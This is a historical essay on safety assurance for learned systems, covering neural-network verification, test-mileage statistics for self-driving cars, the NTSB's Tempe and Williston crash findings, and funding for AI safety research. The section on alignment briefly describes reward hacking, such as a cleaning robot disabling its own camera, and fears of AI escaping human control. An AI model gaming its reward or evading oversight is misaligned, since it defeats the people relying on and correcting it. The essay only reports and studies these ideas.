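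The networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked had an average confidence of 79% to 98% in their wrong answers. Adversarial training made errors rarer, but average confidence in the remaining errors was 81.4%. A car that slows down when its detector reports low confidence would therefore not slow down for many of the detector's mistakes.

Developers need a separate check of how unusual an input is, as Nabney and colleagues recommended in 1997. SMIRK's safety cage is one such check, and Cofer's list of tools for trustworthy machine learning includes another. But these checks also make mistakes, and to measure how many, developers need a good sample of the unfamiliar images that the car will encounter.

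### Proofs about a collision-avoidance system

Unlike a test, which covers one input, a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many. Before 2017, programs that search for such proofs could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units (those between input and output). *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) handled 300-unit networks that engineers wanted to put on aircraft.

The networks belonged to a prototype of ACAS Xu, which tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Its designers had computed the advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. It uses the distance to the intruder,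 two angles and two speeds to score five options, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Engineers had already run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out a fault between the tested points.

Reluplex searches for a counterexample. An engineer enters the network's equations and the negation of the desired property, and the program looks for an input that satisfies both. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

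The two-pixel edge detector with the faulty weight is small enough to check by hand. It should report an edge whenever the right pixel is brighter than the left by more than 0.5, so a counterexample is any such input that it gives a score of zero or less. For these inputs, unit 1 outputs zero because left minus right is negative. With the correct weights, unit 2 outputs the difference, which is more than 0.5, so the score is positive and no counterexample exists. With the faulty weight, unit 2 outputs zero and the score is −0.5, so a left pixel of 0.1 and a right pixel of 0.9 are a counterexample. Tests with 100% coverage had missed this fault.

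In a larger network, the program may be unable to determine whether a unit passes on its sum or outputs zero, and may have to try both. For 300 units, this could mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Reluplex postpones splitting the problem into cases by temporarily allowing a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input. It repairs these violations one at a time and splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same unit five times. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to avoid splitting on the rest.

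Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, seven of which appear below.

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 11 hours |
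| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer for 1 network | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

They also proved the other three properties, each for a single network. The last failure in the table was a real discrepancy between a network and the original advice, which retraining was to correct. The 35 failures in the second row were acceptable because the networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The property was wrong in that case, so people had trouble stating what the networks should do even with a complete table of advice.

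The proofs also rely on rounded arithmetic, which Reluplex uses for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding errors are not a guarantee. The proven properties concern only the networks' advice, so an aircraft could in principle follow acceptable advice at every moment and still collide. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues included the aircraft's movement and the switching between networks in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023). They proved, for five of the 45 networks, that the aircraft stays safe in every scenario they set up.

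*Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou* (Liu, Cofer and Osipychev, 2023) later reported a less reassuring result. It used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, on a Boeing network that had already flown in a controlled experiment with two light aircraft. The network was trained in a simulator rather than from a table. The simulator rewarded it for returning to its route and penalised it for coming within 2,000 metres of another aircraft.

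Liu and colleagues examined cases where the two aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart and a suitable turn would stop them from getting closer. For every angle to the intruder that they sampled, they found cases in which the network commanded a turn that brought the aircraft closer. The network always behaved as expected in only one of the six typical encounters they defined. At one of the points where they tested its stability, a tiny change in the inputs switched its command from a strong left turn to a right turn. They suspect that the network had little training at the 2,000-metre limit because the simulator had rarely brought the aircraft there. Developers could add the counterexamples to the training data.

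### From a few numbers to a camera image

Both aircraft networks take a few numbers with a physical meaning, so an engineer can express "near and approaching from the left" as limits on a distance and some angles. Nobody can express "there is a pedestrian in the image" as limits on 307,200 brightness values, which leaves a verifier with no such property to check. According to Schweiger and colleagues, formal proof requires that engineers can write the assumptions and the desired result as mathematics, that the network is fairly simple, and that its inputs and outputs are restricted.

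Size is the other obstacle. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, assuming its 300 hidden units are spread evenly over the six layers. The four image classifiers that Reznik and colleagues paired have between 44 million and 198 million weights.

Engineers can, however, state a weaker property for images, called local robustness. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define it for one correctly labelled input as the requirement that the network give the same label to every input within a set distance. Proving this for a photograph rules out adversarial examples within that distance. The proof covers infinitely many images, but they all look like the same photograph. A photograph of a pedestrian in a different pose needs a new proof, and developers cannot photograph every pose.

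Many newer verifiers gain speed by calculating bounds instead of splitting cases. In the correct edge detector, if both pixels are between 0.4 and 0.6, each unit outputs at most 0.2. The score is then at most 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, which proves that the detector reports no edge. If the pixels are between 0.3 and 0.7, the same calculation allows a score of up to 0.3, so the verifier returns "unknown". The true maximum is −0.1, because the two units can never both be positive. Kwiatkowska and Zhang explain that such "incomplete" methods can handle larger networks than complete ones like Reluplex, but sometimes fail to reach a verdict.

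Verification tools have become much easier to obtain. MathWorks' commercial software now includes a worked example on the ACAS Xu networks, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, the type most often used for images. But even with a faster verifier, engineers still lack a definition of a pedestrian to verify against. Cofer thinks engineers could already justify simple networks at the highest aviation integrity level, with formal proofs as part of the evidence, provided that the inputs are a few well-defined numbers and "not images".

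## Automated driving: no driver to take over, and too few miles to test

From 2009 to 2015, Google's self-driving cars covered about 1.3 million miles with the automation in control and had 11 crashes, two of which injured someone. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites these figures and mentions that developers had begun presenting their test records to the US Congress. The possible benefits were large because about 32,000 people a year were dying on American roads, human error caused more than 90% of crashes, and a computer never gets drunk or tired.

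A driverless car has to recognise people and vehicles, so a company that wanted to sell one had to show that its learned perception was safe enough for public roads.

### Five problems with the V-model

In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) tried to apply the V-model of ISO 26262 to a fully automated car. They found five areas of difficulty: the absence of a driver, complex requirements, non-deterministic algorithms, learning from examples, and the need to keep working after a fault. They complain in the abstract that software testing is too often "simply a bug hunt", in which engineers test the whole system, patch whatever fails and test again.

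The requirements are complex because a car has to handle many traffic conditions, which can occur together. For example, it has to give way to a pedestrian at night, in snow, and at a crossing where a police officer is overruling the lights, even when all three coincide. Koopman and Wagner suggest phased deployment, in which a car might at first drive only on dry roads in daylight, and its makers would relax the limits as they gathered evidence.

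Non-deterministic algorithms may behave differently when a tester repeats the same test. A route planner, for example, may generate candidate paths at random and pick the best one, so a car may pass an obstacle on the left in one run and on the right in the next. A car that hits the obstacle once in a hundred runs would still pass a single test 99% of the time, and a tester needs about 300 clean runs to rule out that failure rate with 95% confidence.

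Learning from examples is a form of induction. Someone who has seen a thousand swans, all of them white, may conclude that every swan is white, and a network trained without counterexamples can make the same mistake. In their slides, Koopman and Wagner call autonomy based on machine learning "brittle" and say it lacks "legibility". Their later paper, *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation* (2018), recommends building in points where engineers can observe intermediate results, to check that a car passes a test "for the right reason". Such checks could expose a detector that reacts to a crossing's stripes.

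Driver assistance can switch itself off after a fault and let the driver take over. A driverless car must be "fail-operational", meaning it must keep working until it reaches a safe place. Koopman and Wagner suggest keeping the cost down by planning short "safing missions", such as pulling over. Suppose the main computer and its backup each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the backup only has to run for one minute. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of losing both is about 1.7 in 10 billion per hour. It would be 60 times higher if the backup had to run for an hour, as it might in an aircraft.

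Most of these difficulties would remain in a driverless car whose software was written entirely by hand. Machine learning made automated driving harder to assure, but it was only one reason the standard was hard to apply.

Koopman and Wagner's main remedy is to put a safety envelope around the complicated part that drives the car. The envelope is a simple monitor built to a high integrity level. They thought existing software safety methods could handle this design, but certifying the complicated part itself remained a significant challenge.

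### Controllability without a driver

ISO 26262 derives the integrity level from three grades. Severity (S1 to S3) is how badly a failure could injure someone, and exposure (E1 to E4) is how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters. Controllability (C1 to C3) is how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. C1 means at least 99% of drivers could do so, C2 at least 90%, and C3 fewer than 90%. Adding the three digits gives the same level as the standard's table: 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A.

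Suppose a lane-keeping function can fail by letting the car drift slowly towards oncoming traffic. A collision could kill (S3), and the situation arises on almost every trip (E4), but nearly all drivers would notice and steer back (C1). The three numbers add up to 8, so the function needs ASIL B. With nobody at the wheel, controllability becomes C3, the total rises to 10, and the same function needs ASIL D.

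Koopman and Wagner ask in their slides what controllability rating engineers should assign to a fully automated car. The cautious answer is C3 for every hazard. This is easy to apply, but it pushes learned components towards the highest level. Salay and colleagues had found that the techniques still suited to such components are mostly useful at the lower levels.

Engineers could instead treat the automation as the driver and give it credit for avoiding harm. That argument is circular if the automation is what has failed. It works only if a separate system can detect the fault and take over, and engineers then have to show that this system is reliable too.

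Putting a person in the driver's seat does not fully solve the problem either. The 99% in the definition of C1 refers to people who are driving, and someone who has watched a car steer itself for half an hour may react much more slowly.

### How many miles are enough?

A company could try to avoid arguments about design by driving the car until nobody could reasonably doubt its safety. Suppose the car has a probability p of a fatal failure in any one mile, and that the miles are independent. The chance of driving n miles without such a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To have confidence C that the true rate is below p, the company must drive so far that a car with rate p would have had a clean record with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 1 − C gives

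n = −ln(1 − C) / p

To demonstrate a failure rate with 95% confidence, the company has to drive −ln(0.05), or about three, times the average distance between failures at that rate without having one. Braband and Schäbe's figure of 300 million hours for SIL 4 comes from the same calculation, with a rate of one failure in 100 million hours.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Testing needed without a failure |
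|---|---|
| At most one failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| At most 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| At most 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |

The last three rows come from Kalra and Paddock, who used 2013 rates for human drivers in the United States. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. One death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Google's 1.3 million miles without a death could show only that the death rate was below about 230 per 100 million miles, a limit about 210 times the human rate.

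Showing that a car is safer than human drivers usually takes longer still. If its true death rate were 20% lower than theirs, the company would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. The same 100 cars would take about 500 years.

This limit also applies to software without machine learning. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. At that rate, testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

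Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from the drop in a program's failure rate as they fixed its bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes, and finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

Running two separately written programs side by side doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone still has to show that they rarely fail together. Suppose each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are unrelated, both programs fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If just 1% of the failures are shared, they fail together about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often.

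Also in 1993, Littlewood and Strigini asked how much a clean record should change what engineers already believe. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) recalls their example of commercial aviation, where the limited flying before certification added almost nothing to the confidence engineers could claim without it.

A hypothetical example shows how much the starting point matters. A car is either good, with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 10 deaths over the same distance. It drives 10 million miles without a death. A good car would do this 95% of the time, and a bad one 37% of the time.

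| Confidence beforehand that the car is good | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|
| 95% | 98% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 5% | 12% |

Engineers who start at 95% confidence must have got it from something other than driving. With conventional software, it came mostly from traceability, code review and test coverage, which let engineers work around the long-standing shortage of test miles. These are much weaker evidence for a learned component, so its developers start lower in the table, and no feasible amount of test driving makes up the difference.

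Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested on the same mailing list that engineers count crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags would still prevent many crashes from becoming fatal, and 100 cars could cover the necessary million miles or so in a year. This assumes that crashes of automated cars are about as survivable as those of cars driven by people. An automated car could have fewer minor collisions than a human driver and still be worse at detecting pedestrians, whom seat belts and airbags do not protect.

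### What Waymo's fleet has shown

Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with their fleet of 100 cars. In December 2025, Derek Jones called this "just silly" on the mailing list, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would need only 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can show before anyone allows its cars on the road in large numbers. Data from a fleet that is already operating can show whether the cars have been safe so far, which is a different question.

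The robotaxi company Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, publishes such a record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities. It publishes the differences, from which readers can calculate the approximate totals.

| Type of crash | Human drivers (estimated) | Waymo | Difference |
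|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,020 | 180 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate because an estimated 32% of these crashes are never reported to police, but the reduction would still be about 74% without that correction. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the study covered police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024, and Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin, one of the four cities.

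The results apply to the kind of driving Waymo does. Its cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) points out, and its human benchmark excludes freeways.

The evidence on deaths is much thinner. The 271.3 million miles are very close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together. If none of the three or so crashes in that category was fatal, we can be 95% confident that the rate of fatal crashes is below 1.1 per 100 million miles. If all three were fatal, the upper limit is about 2.9.

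Neither limit is below the national rate of 1.09 deaths. That rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because it includes freeway driving and motorcycles. Deaths have probably fallen along with serious injuries, since similar crashes cause both, but the mileage alone does not establish this.

A clearer answer may come sooner than Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion miles suggests, because that figure assumes a car only 20% better than people. Two deaths in 580 million miles would show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles with 95% confidence. A car with a death rate 80% below the human one would have no more than two deaths over that distance about 87% of the time. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles at the end of March, and the fleet added about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace, it would reach 580 million in early 2028.

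### Software updates

All these calculations assume that the car and its use stay the same. Strigini accepts that this is normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful as a best case. If a company has driven too few miles even with all of them counted, it has certainly driven too few once changes to the car or its use rule some of them out.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover years of changing software and a growing service area. If the company released a new version every month and drove 17 million miles with it, an assessor who counted only those miles and saw no deaths could conclude only that the version's death rate was below about 18 per 100 million miles, or 16 times the human rate. A bad update would show up much faster in injuries. The fleet would have about 11 injury crashes a month at Waymo's average rate and 64 at the human rate.

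Waymo's published averages have not worsened as its software changed. It reported 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths at 170 million miles, 94% fewer at 220 million and 95% fewer at 271 million. But each figure includes all the earlier miles, so a recent deterioration would barely affect it.

What the developers changed determines how much of the earlier driving record still counts as evidence, and retraining a network can undermine more of it than editing a line of code. Strigini and colleagues have extended their method to allow for changes in a car or its use, but strong claims remain hard to prove. Waymo describes its fleet data as "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case to evaluate whether its driving system is ready.

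### The crash at Williston

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, examined the two best-known early deaths involving automated driving. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a truck turning left across its path near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, was holding the car at 74 mph, and neither the car nor the driver braked.

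In its 2017 report, the NTSB found that the truck driver had failed to give way and that the Tesla driver had relied too heavily on the automation. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

Tesla had suggested a failure of perception, saying that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white trailer against a bright sky. The NTSB put more weight on the design. Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a truck crossing the car's path, yet drivers could switch it on where such crossings were possible. The system measured attention by whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, which the NTSB considered a poor measure. In ISO 26262 terms, the design relied on controllability but did little to maintain it.

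### The crash at Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with an experimental driving system from Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to supervise. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (70 km/h) and needed about 28 metres to stop. At that speed, it covered 28 metres in 1.4 seconds.

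The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs what the system did. Lidar is a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.

| Seconds before impact | System's classification and action |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her; "other", stationary |
| 4.2 | "Vehicle", stationary |
| 3.9 | "Vehicle", moving along the neighbouring lane |
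| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | "Bicycle", stationary |
| 2.5 | "Bicycle", moving along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | "Other", stationary, partly in the car's path; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; too late to steer around her; the system holds back emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The delay ends; an alarm sounds and the car starts a gradual slowdown |
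| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at about 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, when the car was still about 110 metres away, but the perception system failed to classify her correctly. Its classification kept changing and was never "pedestrian".

Uber's design made this much worse. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never detected that she was steadily crossing the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

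Uber had introduced the one-second delay to keep the car from braking for false alarms. If a collision could no longer be avoided when the delay ended, the system was designed to slow the car gradually and leave emergency braking to the operator.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency brake, but Uber disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that brake prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Koopman and Wagner had proposed a similar safeguard two years earlier, with a simpler system checking the complicated one.

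The NTSB named the probable cause as the failure of the operator, who had been looking at a phone during the trip, to watch the road. It listed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as a contributing factor. The company's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager, had cut the crew from two operators to one some months earlier, and rarely checked the cabin recordings that could have shown inattention. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of automated driving tests.

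A better classifier might have saved Herzberg, but so might several ordinary engineering decisions with the same classifier, such as keeping the record of her movement or leaving Volvo's automatic emergency braking on. The Tempe crash is therefore weaker evidence than its fame suggests for a special discipline of assuring learned components. It better supports the need for safety engineering in general.

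### Whether the crashes started the research

The research began before the crashes, so they cannot have been its starting point. Koopman and Wagner's paper appeared on 5 April 2016, a month before the crash at Williston, and by 18 April Bishop and others were debating Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The FAA also published its study of adaptive systems that April. Salay and colleagues published their analysis of ISO 26262 in 2017, before the crash at Tempe.

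The crashes may still have sped up later work. The Tempe crash in particular gave researchers a public, second-by-second record to study, and gave companies a reason to take researchers' warnings seriously. Publication counts cannot separate that effect from the growth already under way, but the rise that Silva Neto and colleagues found began in 2016, too early for many peer-reviewed papers to have been responses to the Williston crash.

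## Funding programmes, workshops and the two meanings of AI safety

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had funded research on the safety of machines that learn by the time of the Tempe crash in March 2018. So had the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity.

### The first programmes

DARPA (2017) announced its Assured Autonomy programme on 16 August 2017. The armed forces had many unmanned vehicles, but using them in safety-critical work remained "challenging and controversial". Sandeep Neema, the programme's manager, said that engineers had developed the existing safety standards mainly for machines with a person in control, and that current methods assumed a machine stops learning once in service. Like Kalra and Paddock a year earlier, DARPA considered it impractical to prove safety by physical trials alone.

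DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* aims for "continual assurance". Engineers would give a provisional assurance at the design stage, then monitor and update it while the machine operates and its surroundings change.

The University of York (2017) announced the Assuring Autonomy International Programme on 9 November 2017. The Lloyd's Register Foundation gave £10 million and the university £2 million, for five years from January 2018, with John McDermid in charge. Part of the foundation's income comes from the profits of Lloyd's Register, which had worked with Aston University on guidelines for neural networks in the 1990s.

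The reason for the York programme came from a review the foundation had commissioned. *Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems*, by Lane, Bisset and colleagues, drew on a panel of experts who met in London in March 2016. The review was published that October and identified assurance and regulation as one of the biggest obstacles to benefiting from robots. York added that some of the companies advancing the technology did not know established safety practice. This is a different problem from safety methods not fitting the technology, and Uber's self-driving division, which had no dedicated safety manager, was soon an example of it.

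Tim Kelly, who had earlier proposed safety criteria for neural networks with Kurd, presented the programme's open questions in *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme* (Kelly, 2018). He asked how engineers could see enough of what a machine had learned, and whether they could reason in advance about what it would learn in use. They also had to assure its normal behaviour, whereas safety engineering had traditionally concentrated on failures. The programme worked "bottom up" from real prototypes. The first five included medication management in a Derby intensive care unit, Volvo construction machines and road vehicles in Japan.

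In France, the DEEL project (Dependable and Explainable Learning) started on 28 September 2018, and its partners in Quebec joined in May 2019, according to ActuIA, a news site. IRT Saint Exupéry, the Toulouse research institute that helps manage the project, gives its budget as €30 million over five years in *DEEL Project* (2021), though ActuIA reported only "more than 15 million". The main aim was to develop reliable and explainable machine learning, with the related aim of making systems that use it certifiable. Université Laval's *AI at the heart of aircraft* (2020) calls certification a key issue for AI in aerospace and beyond. Fifteen of the 27 partners were companies, and researchers worked in the same building as the companies' engineers. IRT Saint Exupéry counts more than 80 publications from the first phase. A second phase, from January 2024, extends the work to text and to combinations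 of text and images.

Germany's KI Absicherung ("AI safeguarding") was the most expensive of these projects whose budgets are known. It ran from July 2019 to June 2022 and cost €41 million, of which the federal government paid €19.2 million, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*. The German car industry's association initiated the project, and Volkswagen led its 24 partners, including BMW, Bosch and several universities. Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance* describes the goal as a verifiable chain of arguments for the safety of AI in cars. The project was also part of a government strategy to secure the industry's lead in automated driving. A later German project, Safe AI Engineering, has a budget of €34.5 million over three years, according to DLR's *Trustworthy autonomy*, and is also meant to help authorities approve such cars.

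The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research cooperative at Texas A&M University, ran a project called AFE 87 for members including Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The members wanted to know how an applicant could show that a learned function works in all foreseeable conditions, how to tell whether training data are correct and complete, and how much retraining a new sensor would require. They also asked whether a simple monitor could guard any learned component, however complex.

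AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020) concludes that a monitor can keep a learned component safe if it detects and stops the component's bad behaviour quickly enough. The project members expected airliners at first to use only components that stop learning before they enter service, so DARPA's continual assurance addressed a problem that commercial aviation meant to avoid for the time being. They also found a huge literature on machine learning but "little research" on assuring its safety. At least about 130 of the 329 assurance papers counted by Silva Neto and colleagues appeared after the project finished in May 2020.

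### The other AI safety

In June 2016, machine-learning researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, including Amodei and Olah, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper illustrates five problems with an imagined cleaning robot that learns from rewards. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (a negative side effect), or disable its own camera so that it no longer sees any mess (reward hacking). Its owner cannot check every decision it makes (scalable oversight). While it is still learning, it might try a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), and habits it learned in a factory might be dangerous in an office (distribution shift).

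A safety engineer would have recognised most of these problems. Salay and colleagues, for example, describe a car that avoids a penalty by exploiting its own sensors, which is a case of reward hacking. But many of the researchers who took up these problems were worried about a much larger danger. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) trace the field to the fear that AI could become capable enough to escape human control and endanger society as a whole. The field attracted philanthropic organisations concerned with human extinction, and its members also called it "AI safety". Much of it is now called AI alignment, because it tries to make the goals of AI systems match what people want.

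The table compares typical work in the two fields. There are plenty of exceptions.

| | Safety engineering | AI alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Object of study | A particular machine in a particular setting | A learning agent or model, often apart from any one use |
| Harm | Death, injury or damage, graded by severity and likelihood | Behaviour nobody intended, up to the loss of human control |
| Evidence | Hazard analysis, tests and service records, tied together in a safety case | Theory, and experiments on models or in simulated worlds |
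| Publication | Peer-reviewed papers, standards and technical reports | Preprints, online forums and workshops at machine-learning conferences |

The two fields also have different design goals. According to Dean and colleagues, AI safety researchers want a system that could learn any preference a person might have, while engineers with a background in control theory want to know where the boundary between person and machine lies and to keep the machine's behaviour within guaranteed limits. An engineer can work on a vehicle's brakes without a theory of human preferences, since everyone agrees that the vehicle should not hit people.

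Counts of papers capture little of the alignment field because of how its researchers publish. Dean and colleagues noted in 2021 that the field had no conference of its own. The search by Silva Neto and colleagues probably missed most alignment research too.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that people exaggerate the split. They reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and sorted them by the risk they address. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, for example by an agent that can modify its own code. They conclude that AI safety research extends ordinary safety practice, and warn that presenting it as a matter of human extinction could drive away people who work on it for other reasons.

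The review's selection of papers favours this conclusion to some extent. Its search terms included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which brought in many papers on noisy data. It left out forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. It also excluded papers whose results applied only to one very specific use, which would rule out a good deal of safety engineering. The review is good evidence that a large, peer-reviewed middle ground exists, but weaker evidence about the people on either side of it.

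### Workshops for both groups

The two groups began to meet regularly in 2018. In February, AAAI, one of the main AI conferences, hosted a workshop on dependable and secure machine learning. The International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE) was due to hold its first meeting on 18 September in Västerås, Sweden, alongside the safety conference SAFECOMP.

Faria (2018) forwarded the *WAISE 2018* call for papers to a mailing list for safety engineers. The steering committee included Koopman, who had analysed the problems of applying the V-model to driverless cars, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had warned about AI escaping human control. The topics included certification, safety architectures, the "values alignment problem" and all five problems of the cleaning robot.

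SafeAI followed at AAAI in Honolulu on 27 January 2019. The *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*, edited by Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2019), has a session on automated driving directly after one on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. According to dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019*, the invited talk was about why an AGI should not have a utility function, a single score that it tries to maximise. The first paper after it was about robots that plan with simplified models of their surroundings. One of the editors worked for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) helped organise the event. The workshop had 22 papers, according to CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019).

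AISafety met in Macao on 11 and 12 August 2019 as part of IJCAI, another large AI conference. The proceedings' editors included people from the defence and transport company Thales and from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks from technology (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, 2019, *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*). McDermid and the institute's Richard Mallah helped organise SafeAI in New York the following February. In their opening remarks in *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) told participants that their community had to be "voraciously interdisciplinary" and admitted that somebody in the room could probably criticise any paper there harshly.

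Committee lists and programmes show who ran the workshops and who spoke, but not who attended. Safety engineers and machine-learning researchers clearly both took part, though it is harder to say how deeply they engaged with each other. Huáscar Espinoza, of the French research organisation CEA, helped organise all four of these meetings, so a few well-connected people may have done much to bring the groups together. Other events stayed closer to engineering. Ramos, Thieme and colleagues report in *Proceedings of the 1st International Workshop for Autonomous System Safety* on a meeting in Trondheim in March 2019, to which a department of marine technology and an institute for risk sciences had invited 47 experts.

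### Alignment money for safety engineers

From 2023, the two groups also shared funding. On 27 February that year, the US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme with the philanthropic organisations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards it as part of its work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

NSF justified *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) on the grounds that testing a system on a fixed set of examples gives only limited assurance about conditions it has not encountered, a reason York or DARPA could also have given. The call lists two dangers, systems that report unjustified confidence on unfamiliar inputs and systems "competently achieving unintended objectives". The second is close to an alignment researcher's description of reward hacking. NSF would consider the programme a success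 if developers could explain informally why a system was safe to deploy and back the explanation with rigorous evidence, a combination very close to a safety case.

Most of the money went to engineering subjects. The first 11 projects NSF announced were worth $10.9 million, and only two were mainly about generative AI. Others dealt with power grids, self-driving cars and home robots. Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Science of Safe AI*, report that most of the grant holders had backgrounds in control theory, formal proof or software-controlled machines. A workshop in February 2025 brought them together with language model researchers to broaden the discussion. The participants found no single definition of safety. For some, it meant that a drone never hits the ceiling, while for others it meant resistance to attack, or a system that can explain its behaviour and limits to the people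 around it.

### Safety cases for general-purpose models

The safety case was the main idea that alignment researchers borrowed from safety engineers. Developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, needed a way to argue that a new model was safe enough to release. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed several arguments in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer could argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent it from causing one, or that it would behave well even if it could cause one.

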